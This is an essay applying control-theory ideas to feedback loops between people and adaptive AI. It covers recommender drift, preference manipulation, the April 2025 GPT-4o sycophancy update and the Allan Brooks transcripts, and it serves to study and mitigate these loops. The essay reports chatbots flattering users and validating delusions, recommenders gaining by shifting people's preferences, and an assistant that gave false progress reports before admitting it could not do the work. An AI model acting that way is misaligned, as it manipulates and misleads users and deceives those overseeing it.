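# Using control theory to keep feedback loops between people and adaptive AI stable

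## Feedback between people and adaptive AI, in the terms of control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a changing system near a desired behaviour by measuring it and acting on the measurement. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots all use it. Its central object is the feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its input. An adaptive AI system, one that changes in response to its users, forms such a loop with them. People react to its output, it adjusts to their reactions, and the adjusted output reaches people who have themselves changed a little. In the past few years, some control engineers have started to analyse these loops with the tools they already use on aircraft and power grids.

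### One loop and its parts

A news feed uses software to rank posts by how likely a given reader is to click on them. The reader's clicks become data for the next ranking, which then favours the kinds of posts that drew clicks before. Reading the posts may also change what the reader cares about, and therefore what they click on. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this as a set of coupled dynamical systems, in which recommended content is an input to the user, and clicks, purchases and viewing time are outputs that feed back into the recommender. Each part of the loop has a name in control theory, and the example of a heated room makes the names easier to remember.

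| Control term | Meaning | Heated room | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The quantities that, with future inputs, determine how the system develops | Temperature of the air and walls | The reader's current interests and opinions |
| Sensor | Whatever measures the system | Thermometer | Log of clicks and viewing time |
| Controller | The rule that turns measurements into decisions | Thermostat | Ranking model |
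| Actuator | Whatever carries the decisions into the system | Heater | The posts on the screen |
| Disturbance | An outside influence that the controller did not choose | An open window | An election, a friend's remark |
| Target | The value or range that the controller tries to hold | 20 °C | Usually none for the reader's state |

The analogy fits less well in the last row. A thermostat has a target for the state of the room, whereas an ordinary feed's objective, expected engagement, concerns the sensor reading, and its ranking rule doesn't treat any level of interest in a topic as too much. Some recommenders do have a target for the user's state. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre, 2026) describes systems for education, tourism or health care that guide a person towards a stated goal. In the simplest formulation, the user's next state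 is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u represents the recommendations, A how the state evolves by itself, and B the effect of the recommended items. The software plans a sequence of items towards the target, offers a short list, and plans again once the user has chosen.

Who counts as the controller is partly a modelling choice. A reader who hides posts to clean up a feed, for example, is regulating the software. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) use one loop for both parties, in which each compares a perceived situation with a reference and acts on the difference. They offer this as a way to organise design questions and say that nobody has yet validated it as a predictive theory.

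De Pasquale and colleagues also give a toy model of the feed. A reader's opinion is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the stance of the content is r. The reader's next opinion is (1 − α)x + αr, where α is how far one round of content moves the reader. To increase engagement, the feed serves r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two readers who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty rounds. The model demonstrates a mechanism but is not evidence about real readers, because it assumes that people engage only with what they already agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with things that enrage them.

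### Three speeds

Such a loop usually runs at several speeds. The fastest feedback happens within a session. For example, when a viewer lingers on a video about knee surgery, the next few recommendations change. In a chatbot, the conversation is the state. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write each reply as a function of the context so far, and the next context as the old one updated with the reply and any response from the outside world. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the session.

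A slower loop runs across sessions, through personalisation or memory. Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers and score a match by multiplying the two lists. If new clicks update the user's list, the next session starts where the last one ended. A chatbot that stores notes about its user creates the same kind of loop.

The slowest loop is retraining, in which developers refit the model's weights to data that the earlier version helped produce. This loop affects even people who never clicked on anything unusual. De Pasquale and colleagues describe one way this happens. A model that is less accurate for some group gives its members poorer recommendations, so they engage less and generate less data, and the next model serves them no better.

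Amo Alonso and Pavone treat both retraining and moment-to-moment correction as feedback. The two differ in which state they act on and how fast that state changes. They conclude that retraining cannot respond to a situation nobody anticipated, so something has to sense and correct the model while it runs. It seems just as important that correcting a single conversation may leave the stored profile unchanged, so the drift can resume in a later one.

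### The simplest loop

Most of the basic ideas show up in a model with a single number. Call e the deviation of some quantity, say a reader's interest in a topic, from a baseline. After each trip round the loop the next deviation is g times the present one plus a constant push d:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + d

The push might be a slight, permanent bias in the ranking towards sensational posts. The factor g is the loop gain, the amount by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small deviation. When g is positive, the loop adds to the deviation, which is called reinforcing feedback or, among control engineers, positive feedback. When g is negative, the loop opposes the deviation. This is negative feedback, which in this sense has nothing to do with a bad rating or a thumbs-down.

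Starting from zero, the deviations are d, then d(1 + g), then d(1 + g + g²), and so on. For any g between −1 and 1 this sum settles at d/(1 − g). With d = 1:

| Loop gain g | First five deviations | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 | Settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64, 6.11 | Grows without limit |
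| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | Settles at 0.67 |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44 | Swings ever wider |

At g = 0.9 the loop is stable in the engineer's sense, which means only that the deviation eventually stops growing. A push of 1 still produces a deviation of 10, and the loop takes 29 rounds to come within 5 per cent of its final value, compared with 5 rounds at g = 0.5. Over the first few rounds, a loop with g = 0.9 looks fairly similar to one with g = 1.1, although only the first will level off.

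The bottom row shows that negative feedback can, counterintuitively, make a loop unstable if it is too strong. With a gain of −1.5, each response opposes the deviation before it but is 1.5 times as large, so the loop overshoots to one side, then further to the other.

Engineers measure how close a stable loop is to instability by its stability margin, the amount by which the gain or the delay could grow before the loop became unstable. MathWorks' *Stability Analysis*, a reference page for engineering software, says that smaller margins make stability more fragile. In the one-variable loop with positive g, the gain margin is 1/g. At g = 0.5 it is 2, so the gain could double. At g = 0.9 it is 1.11, so a rise of about 11 per cent would use it up. The deviation becomes sensitive to changes in g well before that point. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the settled deviation from 2 to 2.22,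 while raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the deviation from 10 to 20.

The toy feed shows where g might come from. Suppose the feed responds to a deviation e with content at k times e from the same baseline. The opinion rule then gives g = 1 − α + αk. If the feed matches the reader's deviation exactly, k = 1 and g = 1, which leaves no margin, so any constant push accumulates round after round. With α = 0.1, a feed that doubles the deviation has g = 1.1. But a high g doesn't prove that the software is amplifying anything. With the same α, a feed that doesn't respond to the reader at all (k = 0) still has g = 0.9, because people who change slowly keep most of their deviation from one round to the next.

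A gain above 1 means that small deviations grow, but it doesn't determine where they end up. They grow without limit in the equation, but an opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 can't go past the end of the scale. A gain can be interpreted only if the report of it specifies the loop and what counts as one round. A deviation that grows by 2 per cent a round doubles in 35 rounds, which could be an afternoon of chatting, five weeks of daily visits, or 35 retrainings.

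### The rest of the vocabulary

An equilibrium is a state that the loop stays in unless something disturbs it. The g = 1.1 loop also has one, at −10, but even the smallest disturbance sends the deviation away from it permanently. Engineers call an equilibrium stable if the system stays nearby after a small disturbance, and in the cases that matter here the system also returns to it. A stable equilibrium can be undesirable. In the toy feed, for example, both extremes of opinion are stable, which is called bistability.

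Damping is anything that slows or smooths a system's response so that it overshoots less. It can stabilize a loop that overshoots, but it only slows the growth in a loop that reinforces deviations. If the loop takes only half of each step that the equation prescribes, a gain of −1.5 becomes −0.25, and the deviation settles at 0.4, the equilibrium it previously kept overshooting. With the same change, a gain of 1.1 becomes 1.05, so the deviation still grows without limit, but more slowly.

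Delay is the time a response takes to arrive after a deviation. It can make a sound correction harmful because, as the MIT OpenCourseWare course text explains, corrective action does not change the error at once.

A system is observable if measurements over time are enough to work out its state. For example, two photographs of a car taken a second apart reveal its speed, which a single photograph does not. A person's state is harder to work out. A reader who never clicked on an item may have disliked it or never seen it, and the log looks the same either way. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat a person's beliefs and intentions as part of the state of the joint system, and assume that the AI generally has no direct access to them.

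A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring its state from any starting point to any desired one. A feed can change which articles a person sees. If loneliness drives the late-night scrolling and no choice of articles affects loneliness, the feed cannot control that part of the state, however good its ranking model is.

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed a way to prove stability without solving the equations. The proof requires a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If such a quantity exists, the system must approach the equilibrium, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. In the one-variable loop, the squared distance from equilibrium can serve as this quantity. Each round multiplies it by g², so it falls exactly when g lies between −1 and 1. The method also works on nonlinear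 loops, which is its main advantage for modelling people. However, it doesn't show whether the equilibrium is desirable. For a reader in the toy feed who starts above 0.5, the squared distance from total conviction falls every round, which proves that the reader converges to an extreme.

### From gunners to chatbots

The idea of including people in the equations is about eighty years old. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalls working with the engineer Julian Bigelow during the Second World War to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. One person flew the plane and another usually aimed the gun, so the calculation had to include the characteristics of both. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback, in which the gap between intended and actual motion becomes a new input that shrinks the gap. They also knew that feedback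 can fail in machines, as when a ship's steering engine corrects too sharply and with a delay. The rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further, and the mechanism goes into what Wiener called "a wild oscillation", as in the g = −1.5 row of the table.

So they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there is an illness in which a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots and begins to swing uncontrollably. There is one, called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. The three published a paper in 1943 that extended the idea of negative feedback from machines to animals and intentional human action. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, from the Santa Fe Institute's press, treats this extension as the founding of the field. Wiener took the field's name from the Greek for steersman, partly in honour of James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, the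 devices that regulate the speed of engines.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added a limit on what any regulator can achieve. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents it as a game on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with three possible responses to nine possible disturbances cannot get the number of different outcomes below three. This is because the regulator can repeat an outcome in a new row only by switching to a new column. After three rows it has used every column, so the fourth row forces a new outcome. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety". For example, a photographer with twenty distinct kinds of subject needs a camera with at least twenty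 settings.

For a feed, the law implies that one global slider for "more diverse content" is a poor match for millions of readers who drift in different directions for different reasons. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that a regulator can sometimes manage with few responses, because variety can also decline by itself. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complex environment using only two actions, more random movement or less. Ashby's own extension of the law partly answers this objection, since it requires correspondingly fewer responses where different disturbances lead to the same outcome anyway. The number of responses a feed needs then depends largely on how many disturbances people can absorb without help, which no theorem can determine.

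Ashby also noticed a drawback of the most common kind of regulator, which regulates by error and so can't act until some error has occurred. The thermostat of a water bath, for example, gets no information when somebody approaches with a cold flask, and reacts only once the water has begun to cool. A recommender that adjusts after users complain has the same drawback, and because the error in this case is harm to a person, someone is harmed before it adjusts.

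Researchers have returned to these ideas because the usual way of making AI safe is to focus mainly on its outputs. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that the consequences of an output depend on what people do next, so nobody can judge it in isolation. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with heating food. "Take a bowl" is harmless by itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave two steps later. Control engineers have long worked on similar problems, such as a car accelerating towards a traffic jam, which may already be unable to stop in time even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

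Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, as a reason for optimism, that engineers made jet engines and chemical plants dependable without fully understanding them, by measuring a few relevant quantities and correcting those as they went. It is much less clear whether this approach would work with people, who, unlike jet engines, can change what they want. The same paper also describes the loop between a model and the outside world as unknown, only partly observed and outside the model's control.

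Still, the approach already yields results that a designer could use. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) set up a recommender whose objective rewards engagement and penalises both polarisation and pulling users far from where they would otherwise have been. They prove that the loop is stable under explicit conditions on the weights given to these terms. When the weight on engagement is too large, the loop can become unstable and work against the goals set by its designer.

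## Mapping the loop and deciding what must stay within bounds

A feed or a chatbot usually sits inside several loops at once, and a correction aimed at the wrong one may do nothing. Designers therefore need a map before they need a controller. Drawing one takes four steps:

1. List who acts on whom. The list should include people who never use the software, such as the managers who decide which version to release.
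2. Mark the sign and speed of each link. A link is positive if more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and negative if it leads to less.
3. Name the harmful states, concretely enough that two observers would agree on whether somebody was in one.
4. Choose the variables to keep within bounds. A useful variable gives warning before the harm happens and responds to something the designer can adjust.

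A loop with an odd number of negative links opposes deviations, and any other loop reinforces them. The heated room has one negative link (more warmth leads to less heating), so its loop opposes deviations. In the feed, the links between interest in a topic and posts about it are both positive, so its loop reinforces deviations.

### Where a decision can feed back

Links are easy to leave out of the list in step 1. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist for software that makes decisions about people. It divides the process into stages and sorts loops by the stage that the decision changes.

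| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion |
| Feature | The data that describe the person | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises |
| Model | The data used for retraining | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans |
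| Outcome | The event that the software tries to predict | A "risky" borrower gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

An individual loop changes the reader, while a feature loop changes only the feed's record of the reader. Both may produce the same log of clicks, but deleting the record undoes only the feature loop's change. If the reader has changed, the next record will look much like the old one.

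Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 people to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the outcome loop, a recommendation made a click more likely regardless of the user's real interest. The model, retrained on those clicks, came to overestimate one group's interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and underestimate the other's by about as much. In the feature loop, by contrast, new clicks gradually corrected the software's initial underestimate of one group's interest. The researchers chose the rules of the simulation, so the numbers illustrate mechanisms and don't predict what a real platform would do.

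Because of results like these, Pagan and colleagues care less about a loop's sign than about whether and where it settles. They are right that the sign alone doesn't determine whether a loop is harmful, but they overstate slightly when they write that positive feedback always destabilises a linear system. The one-variable loop with a gain of 0.5 is linear, reinforcing and stable.

Some people also respond strategically. An applicant may open several credit lines to improve a credit score without becoming better at repaying loans. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial, meaning only that the person and the decision-maker have different goals.

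### The interface as part of the loop

People interact with a ranking model only through an interface, such as a screen with buttons. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) treats this interface as a separate part of the loop. In its model, Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI), the AI is the controller and the user is the process it acts on. The interface is both the actuator, because it presents the AI's output, and the sensor, because it records the user's reaction.

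DECAI guides an evaluator through five questions. What condition is the user in, for example how experienced or upset? Which design features matter, and what do they encourage or discourage? How do those features affect the user? How does that effect change over repeated cycles? How often does each part of the loop update?

One example from Ibrahim and colleagues is TikTok's "not interested" option, which at the time was behind the share button or a long press. A teenager who recognises a video as harmful might not find the option and might keep watching, and the software would count the viewing time as interest. If so, the reinforcing link comes partly from a bad sensor, and moving the option could weaken the link without changing the ranking model. They offer this as a hypothesis to test experimentally. Evidence on long-term effects was scarce when they wrote. Only about a quarter of the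 27 articles in their review addressed such effects, and only briefly.

The evaluator's control objective in DECAI is to minimise harm to the user, but the software acting as the controller may be maximising something else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a well-documented case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the cost of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

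OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when reward signals score them highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In control terms, the update strengthened a reinforcing link and weakened an opposing one.

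A New York Times investigation adds the company's internal decisions to the picture. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together with OpenAI's accounts, their reporting suggests a map like this:

| Link | Effect on sycophancy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable reply → user's confidence → next message | Reinforcing, for some users | Minutes |
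| Stored memory → later replies | Reinforcing in some cases | Across sessions |
| Thumbs-up for agreeable replies → training | Reinforcing | Months |
| User preference and return visits → choice of version | Reinforcing | Each release |
| Primary reward signal → training | Opposing, but weaker after the update | Months |
| Complaints → new instructions and rollback | Opposing | Days |

In Pagan and colleagues' terms, the ratings created a model loop, and the validation of doubts created an individual loop. There may also have been a sampling loop, if people who dislike flattery used the chatbot less and so rated fewer replies.

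OpenAI treated user approval and return visits as targets. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway and says it did so because of positive signals from users who had tried it. OpenAI also scores responses for things like correctness and safety, but approval had no upper bound, so no amount of it could have counted as a warning.

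The other tests also missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Averages are also a poor way to find rare harms. After introducing a less validating model, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average rating.

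Some users complained straight away, and after two days of monitoring OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal about five. That is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but slow compared with the loop inside a conversation, which can repeat dozens of times in an evening.

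The rollback also didn't return the system to a safe state. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of them. The company kept that version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's release process didn't include a measure of sycophancy, so the company could restore an earlier version but had no agreed range for the behaviour to return to. It then promised to add such a measure and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

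### Who sets the target

OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This has a serious problem when the software can change what satisfies people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy content. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see it all the time. The first exposure scores −100 by his present values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. Software that adds up Bob's satisfaction, as he judges it at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

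Judging everything by Bob's initial values prevents the conversion. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the software first learns his values, the software will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or was impractically cautious, often recommending that the AI do nothing. They also point out that the numbers alone can't determine which influence is legitimate. The same numbers could describe a child who hates practising the piano until she gets good at it, and most people would welcome that influence.

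This is the basis of an objection to stabilising people's opinions at all. Holding someone's opinion near a target is steering, even if the target is moderate and the designer means well. Holding it where it already is can be steering too, because people sometimes need to change their minds. The mathematics doesn't prevent misuse. For example, *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) proves that targeted recommendations can bring people to a chosen opinion from any starting point and identifies the fastest way to do it, which both a public health agency and a propagandist could use.

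The objection seems correct but limited, so the useful question is whether a designer can keep a loop within bounds without choosing anyone's opinions.

One option is to set bounds on the system's influence rather than on the person's views. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimated how users' preferences would develop if a recommender picked items at random. They then trained a recommender to choose items that users would also value under those preferences and under their initial ones. In simulation, this reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the value of the chosen items, measured by users' initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase engagement, so the loss of engagement on a real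 platform could be quite different.

Besides reducing engagement, the method penalises good changes, such as a listener coming to love opera through recommendations. A random feed is also not neutral, since it shows people more of whatever the catalogue has most of.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the software's incentive to influence people, which does not necessarily reduce the influence itself. They score each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, so changing those preferences does not raise the score. Preferences may still drift as a side effect, and a feed may still make people anxious by accident. The approach is therefore safe only if undirected influence rarely does harm, and proving that about a particular system is an open problem.

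Another approach is to base the target on the user's considered wishes. Someone may watch short videos for two hours while wishing they wanted to read a book instead. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that clicks are poor evidence of such second-order desires, which people endorse on reflection, and favours recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations. This respects autonomy better than letting a company choose the target, but it requires effort from users. Their answers are also less reliable than they look because, as Brown acknowledges, people construct some preferences only when asked about them, so asking can influence the answer.

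People's considered wishes also change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The developer has to decide which request the assistant should follow. ChatGPT's later menu of personalities lets users make a similar choice, but after weeks of flattery, a user may well choose more of it.

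Users can also regulate their own exposure. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less when recommendations pull them away from an "innate opinion", and who eventually stop if the recommended opinions are far enough from it. The user's own opinion remains the target, but keeping to it can mean giving up the service. The model also assumes that people have an innate opinion to return to and notice when they are leaving it.

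A designer could instead limit only how fast opinions change, without choosing where they should end up. In the toy feed from the previous section, a reader who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.98 after 30 rounds. If no round can move the reader by more than 0.01, the reader still reaches the same extreme, but after 54 rounds. The extra time gives people and monitors a chance to notice the drift. But the limit would also slow down someone who has just learned that a symptom is dangerous and ought to change their mind at once. An exception for good reasons would require somebody to decide which reasons are good, which brings back much of the original problem.

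For a chatbot, the least intrusive option is probably to bound the model's conduct, for instance how often it endorses a false claim because the user believes it. This requires a standard of accuracy but no target for the user's opinions in general. Its main weakness is that harm can build up through replies that are each acceptable. Nina Vasan is a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory helped to test GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

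## Measuring what the system cannot see directly

A limit on a harmful state is useful only if somebody can tell when a person is in it. Logs don't directly record compulsions, false beliefs or growing isolation, so a designer has to infer them from behaviour. The practical test of observability is whether two people in different states could leave the same record, however long anyone watched. If they could, no analysis of that record will tell them apart.

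### A preference and a habit

Suppose a reader clicks on p + h of every 100 crime stories a feed shows. The preference p is constant, but the habit h shrinks to a fraction r of its size each week, so if r = 0.5, it halves weekly. A designer who worries about compulsive reading wants to know h, but the log contains only the total, p + h.

A reader's clicks are p + h in the first week and p + rh in the second, where p is preference and h is habit. Subtracting the second week's clicks from the first's gives h = (first − second)/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, a reader who clicks 10 times and then 8 times has a habit of 4 and a preference of 6.

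Engineers run the same check with an observability matrix. Each row lists how much each unknown contributes to one measurement. Here the rows are (1, 1) and (1, r), and the determinant is r − 1. If the determinant is zero, the second row adds no information to the first. This happens only when r = 1, which means the habit never fades and so behaves exactly like a preference.

At r = 0.99 the determinant is −0.01, so habit and preference can still be separated in theory, but mostly not in practice. The same reader's clicks fall from 10 to 9.96. If noise lowers the second figure by 0.1, to 9.86, the formula gives a habit of 14 and a preference of −4, because dividing by 0.01 magnifies the error a hundredfold. Real noise is much larger, since a count that averages 10 varies by about 3 through chance. Averaging over many similar readers helps, but matching the precision at r = 0.5 would take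 about 2,500 times as many readers.

The designer could also wait longer between measurements. A habit with r = 0.99 halves in 69 weeks, so two measurements that far apart would work as well as measurements in consecutive weeks do at r = 0.5. But the calculation would then be valid only if the reader's real preference hadn't changed in well over a year, which is hard to believe.

### Why data from a running loop mislead

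A feed can make a short-lived habit look long-lasting. Suppose a reader's habit of clicking on crime news would halve every week if left alone, but the feed responds to the clicks with enough extra crime stories to restore 49 of the lost 50 percentage points. The habit then shrinks by only 1 per cent a week, which brings back the r = 0.99 problem. A designer who knew how strongly the stories rebuild the habit could correct for this, but that is usually one of the things the designer is trying to learn from the data.

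The log can also make it hard to separate causes. During an election, readers become more interested in politics and the feed shows them more of it, so political posts and political interest rise together even if the posts had no effect on that interest. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in robots. A walking robot needs a working balance controller while engineers collect data, and that controller reacts to disturbances nobody has measured. A neural network trained on the data then learns the effects of those disturbances as if they were part of the robot's own motion.

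Good control makes a system harder to learn about. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by running the heater hard on cold days and barely at all on mild ones. Someone who had only the records of heating and room temperature might conclude that the heater has no effect. Lippi calls this the identifiability trap, in which a well-stabilised system varies too little for anyone to learn how it works. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated mechanical joint, but the trap should apply to people too. If a chatbot becomes more cautious whenever a user seems distressed, its logs contain no cases of it being less cautious with a user who seemed distressed.

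A system can separate its effects on users from their existing interests if something other than their behaviour decides what they see, at least some of the time. With randomised exposure, the feed fills a few positions by chance. Users' interests can't have caused those choices, so any difference in what users do afterwards is an effect of the posts. This method takes little effort, but it mainly captures the short-term effects of single posts.

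During a pause, the system stops personalising for a few weeks and shows everyone a fixed selection. In the crime-news example, the feed stops rebuilding the habit, r returns to 0.5, and the drop in clicks reveals how much of the reading was habitual.

To detect effects that are too slow for either method, a platform can set up a long-run holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a feature for months or years. Rare harms require a large group. OpenAI found signs of possible psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. If that is the normal rate, a study needs about 34,000 people in each group, which a large platform can easily manage, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a feature has doubled the rate.

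The feature can still affect a holdout group indirectly, though. People in the group talk to friends who have the feature, and they usually get a model retrained on everyone else's data. Measuring the retraining loop would require a separate model trained only on the holdout group's data, and a company may not want to pay for one.

Researchers also should not randomise everything. Withdrawing crisis safeguards from suicidal users would produce very informative data, but it might kill someone. Researchers can still randomise between two responses that both seem safe.

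### Comparing the sensors

Adding a different sensor often helps more than collecting more of the same data. Suppose a survey could measure the reader's lasting preference directly. Its row in the observability matrix would be (1, 0). Placing that row below the one for the first week's clicks, (1, 1), gives a determinant of 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, which is a hundred times the size of the determinant from clicks alone at r = 0.99. The new determinant doesn't depend on r, so the two unknowns can be separated even if the habit never fades.

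No real survey is that clean. Each available sensor has its own delay, bias and cost to privacy:

| Sensor | Delay | Main bias | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | Seconds | Reflect what the system showed, and count compulsion as interest | Small per click, large for a long history |
| Surveys | Days to months | Few people answer, and those who do may differ from the rest | Fairly low, since people choose what to disclose |
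| Text classifiers | Seconds, if they run live | False alarms, and harm in unfamiliar wording | High, since software and sometimes staff read private conversations |
| Belief questions | Minutes to weeks | Asking can change the answer | High for politics, religion or health |
| Usage patterns, such as hours per day | Hours to weeks | Heavy use may mean work, loneliness or mania | Moderate, since they reveal sleep and routine |

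Recommenders rely on clicks because they are fast and plentiful. But De Pasquale and colleagues point out that items near the top of a list attract attention whatever their merits, and that people's reactions partly follow what others seem to like. They add that platforms find it difficult to use long-term satisfaction instead because the data are sparse and arrive late.

Asking users what they believe comes closest to measuring the state directly. A chatbot could ask a user every week how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a theory they have been discussing is true. A rise from 20 to 95 with no new evidence would be a warning sign that would not appear in a click log. However, the question might prompt the user to reconsider, which is good for the user but spoils the measurement.

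The obvious sensor for conversations is a text classifier, software that labels messages by type. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* tests a simple one by instructing a general-purpose language model to look for signs that a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond. The 2025 study evaluates each dialogue five times independently and combines the results at three levels of sensitivity. It found such signs in both users' prompts and chatbots' replies, sometimes as early as the first prompt. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by another language model, so it is weak evidence about real users.

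Reading messages one at a time also misses gradual change. Monperrus and Stenqvist, in an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), warn that a chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicidal thoughts and then become more accommodating as the user pushes back. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch more. OpenAI describes a conversation in which the assistant kept a user waiting for hours and then said it couldn't do the work. An automated judge inferred from the contradiction that the earlier progress reports were false, which no single message would have revealed.

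Rare harms are also hard to measure because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose 700 people in a million are in crisis, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in 17 would be right. Somebody then has to sort the real cases from the false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material, and a reviewer who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

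### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

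OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published classifiers that March for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages. The classifiers labelled more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming the user's uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

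Adler did this afterwards, so the labels don't prove that OpenAI had a warning at the time. The company had called the classifiers a first step and had not committed to using them. When Landymore wrote *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, OpenAI still had not said whether it was using them. Adler told Nolan (2025), in an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". There is no public evidence that any flag led to action during the conversation.

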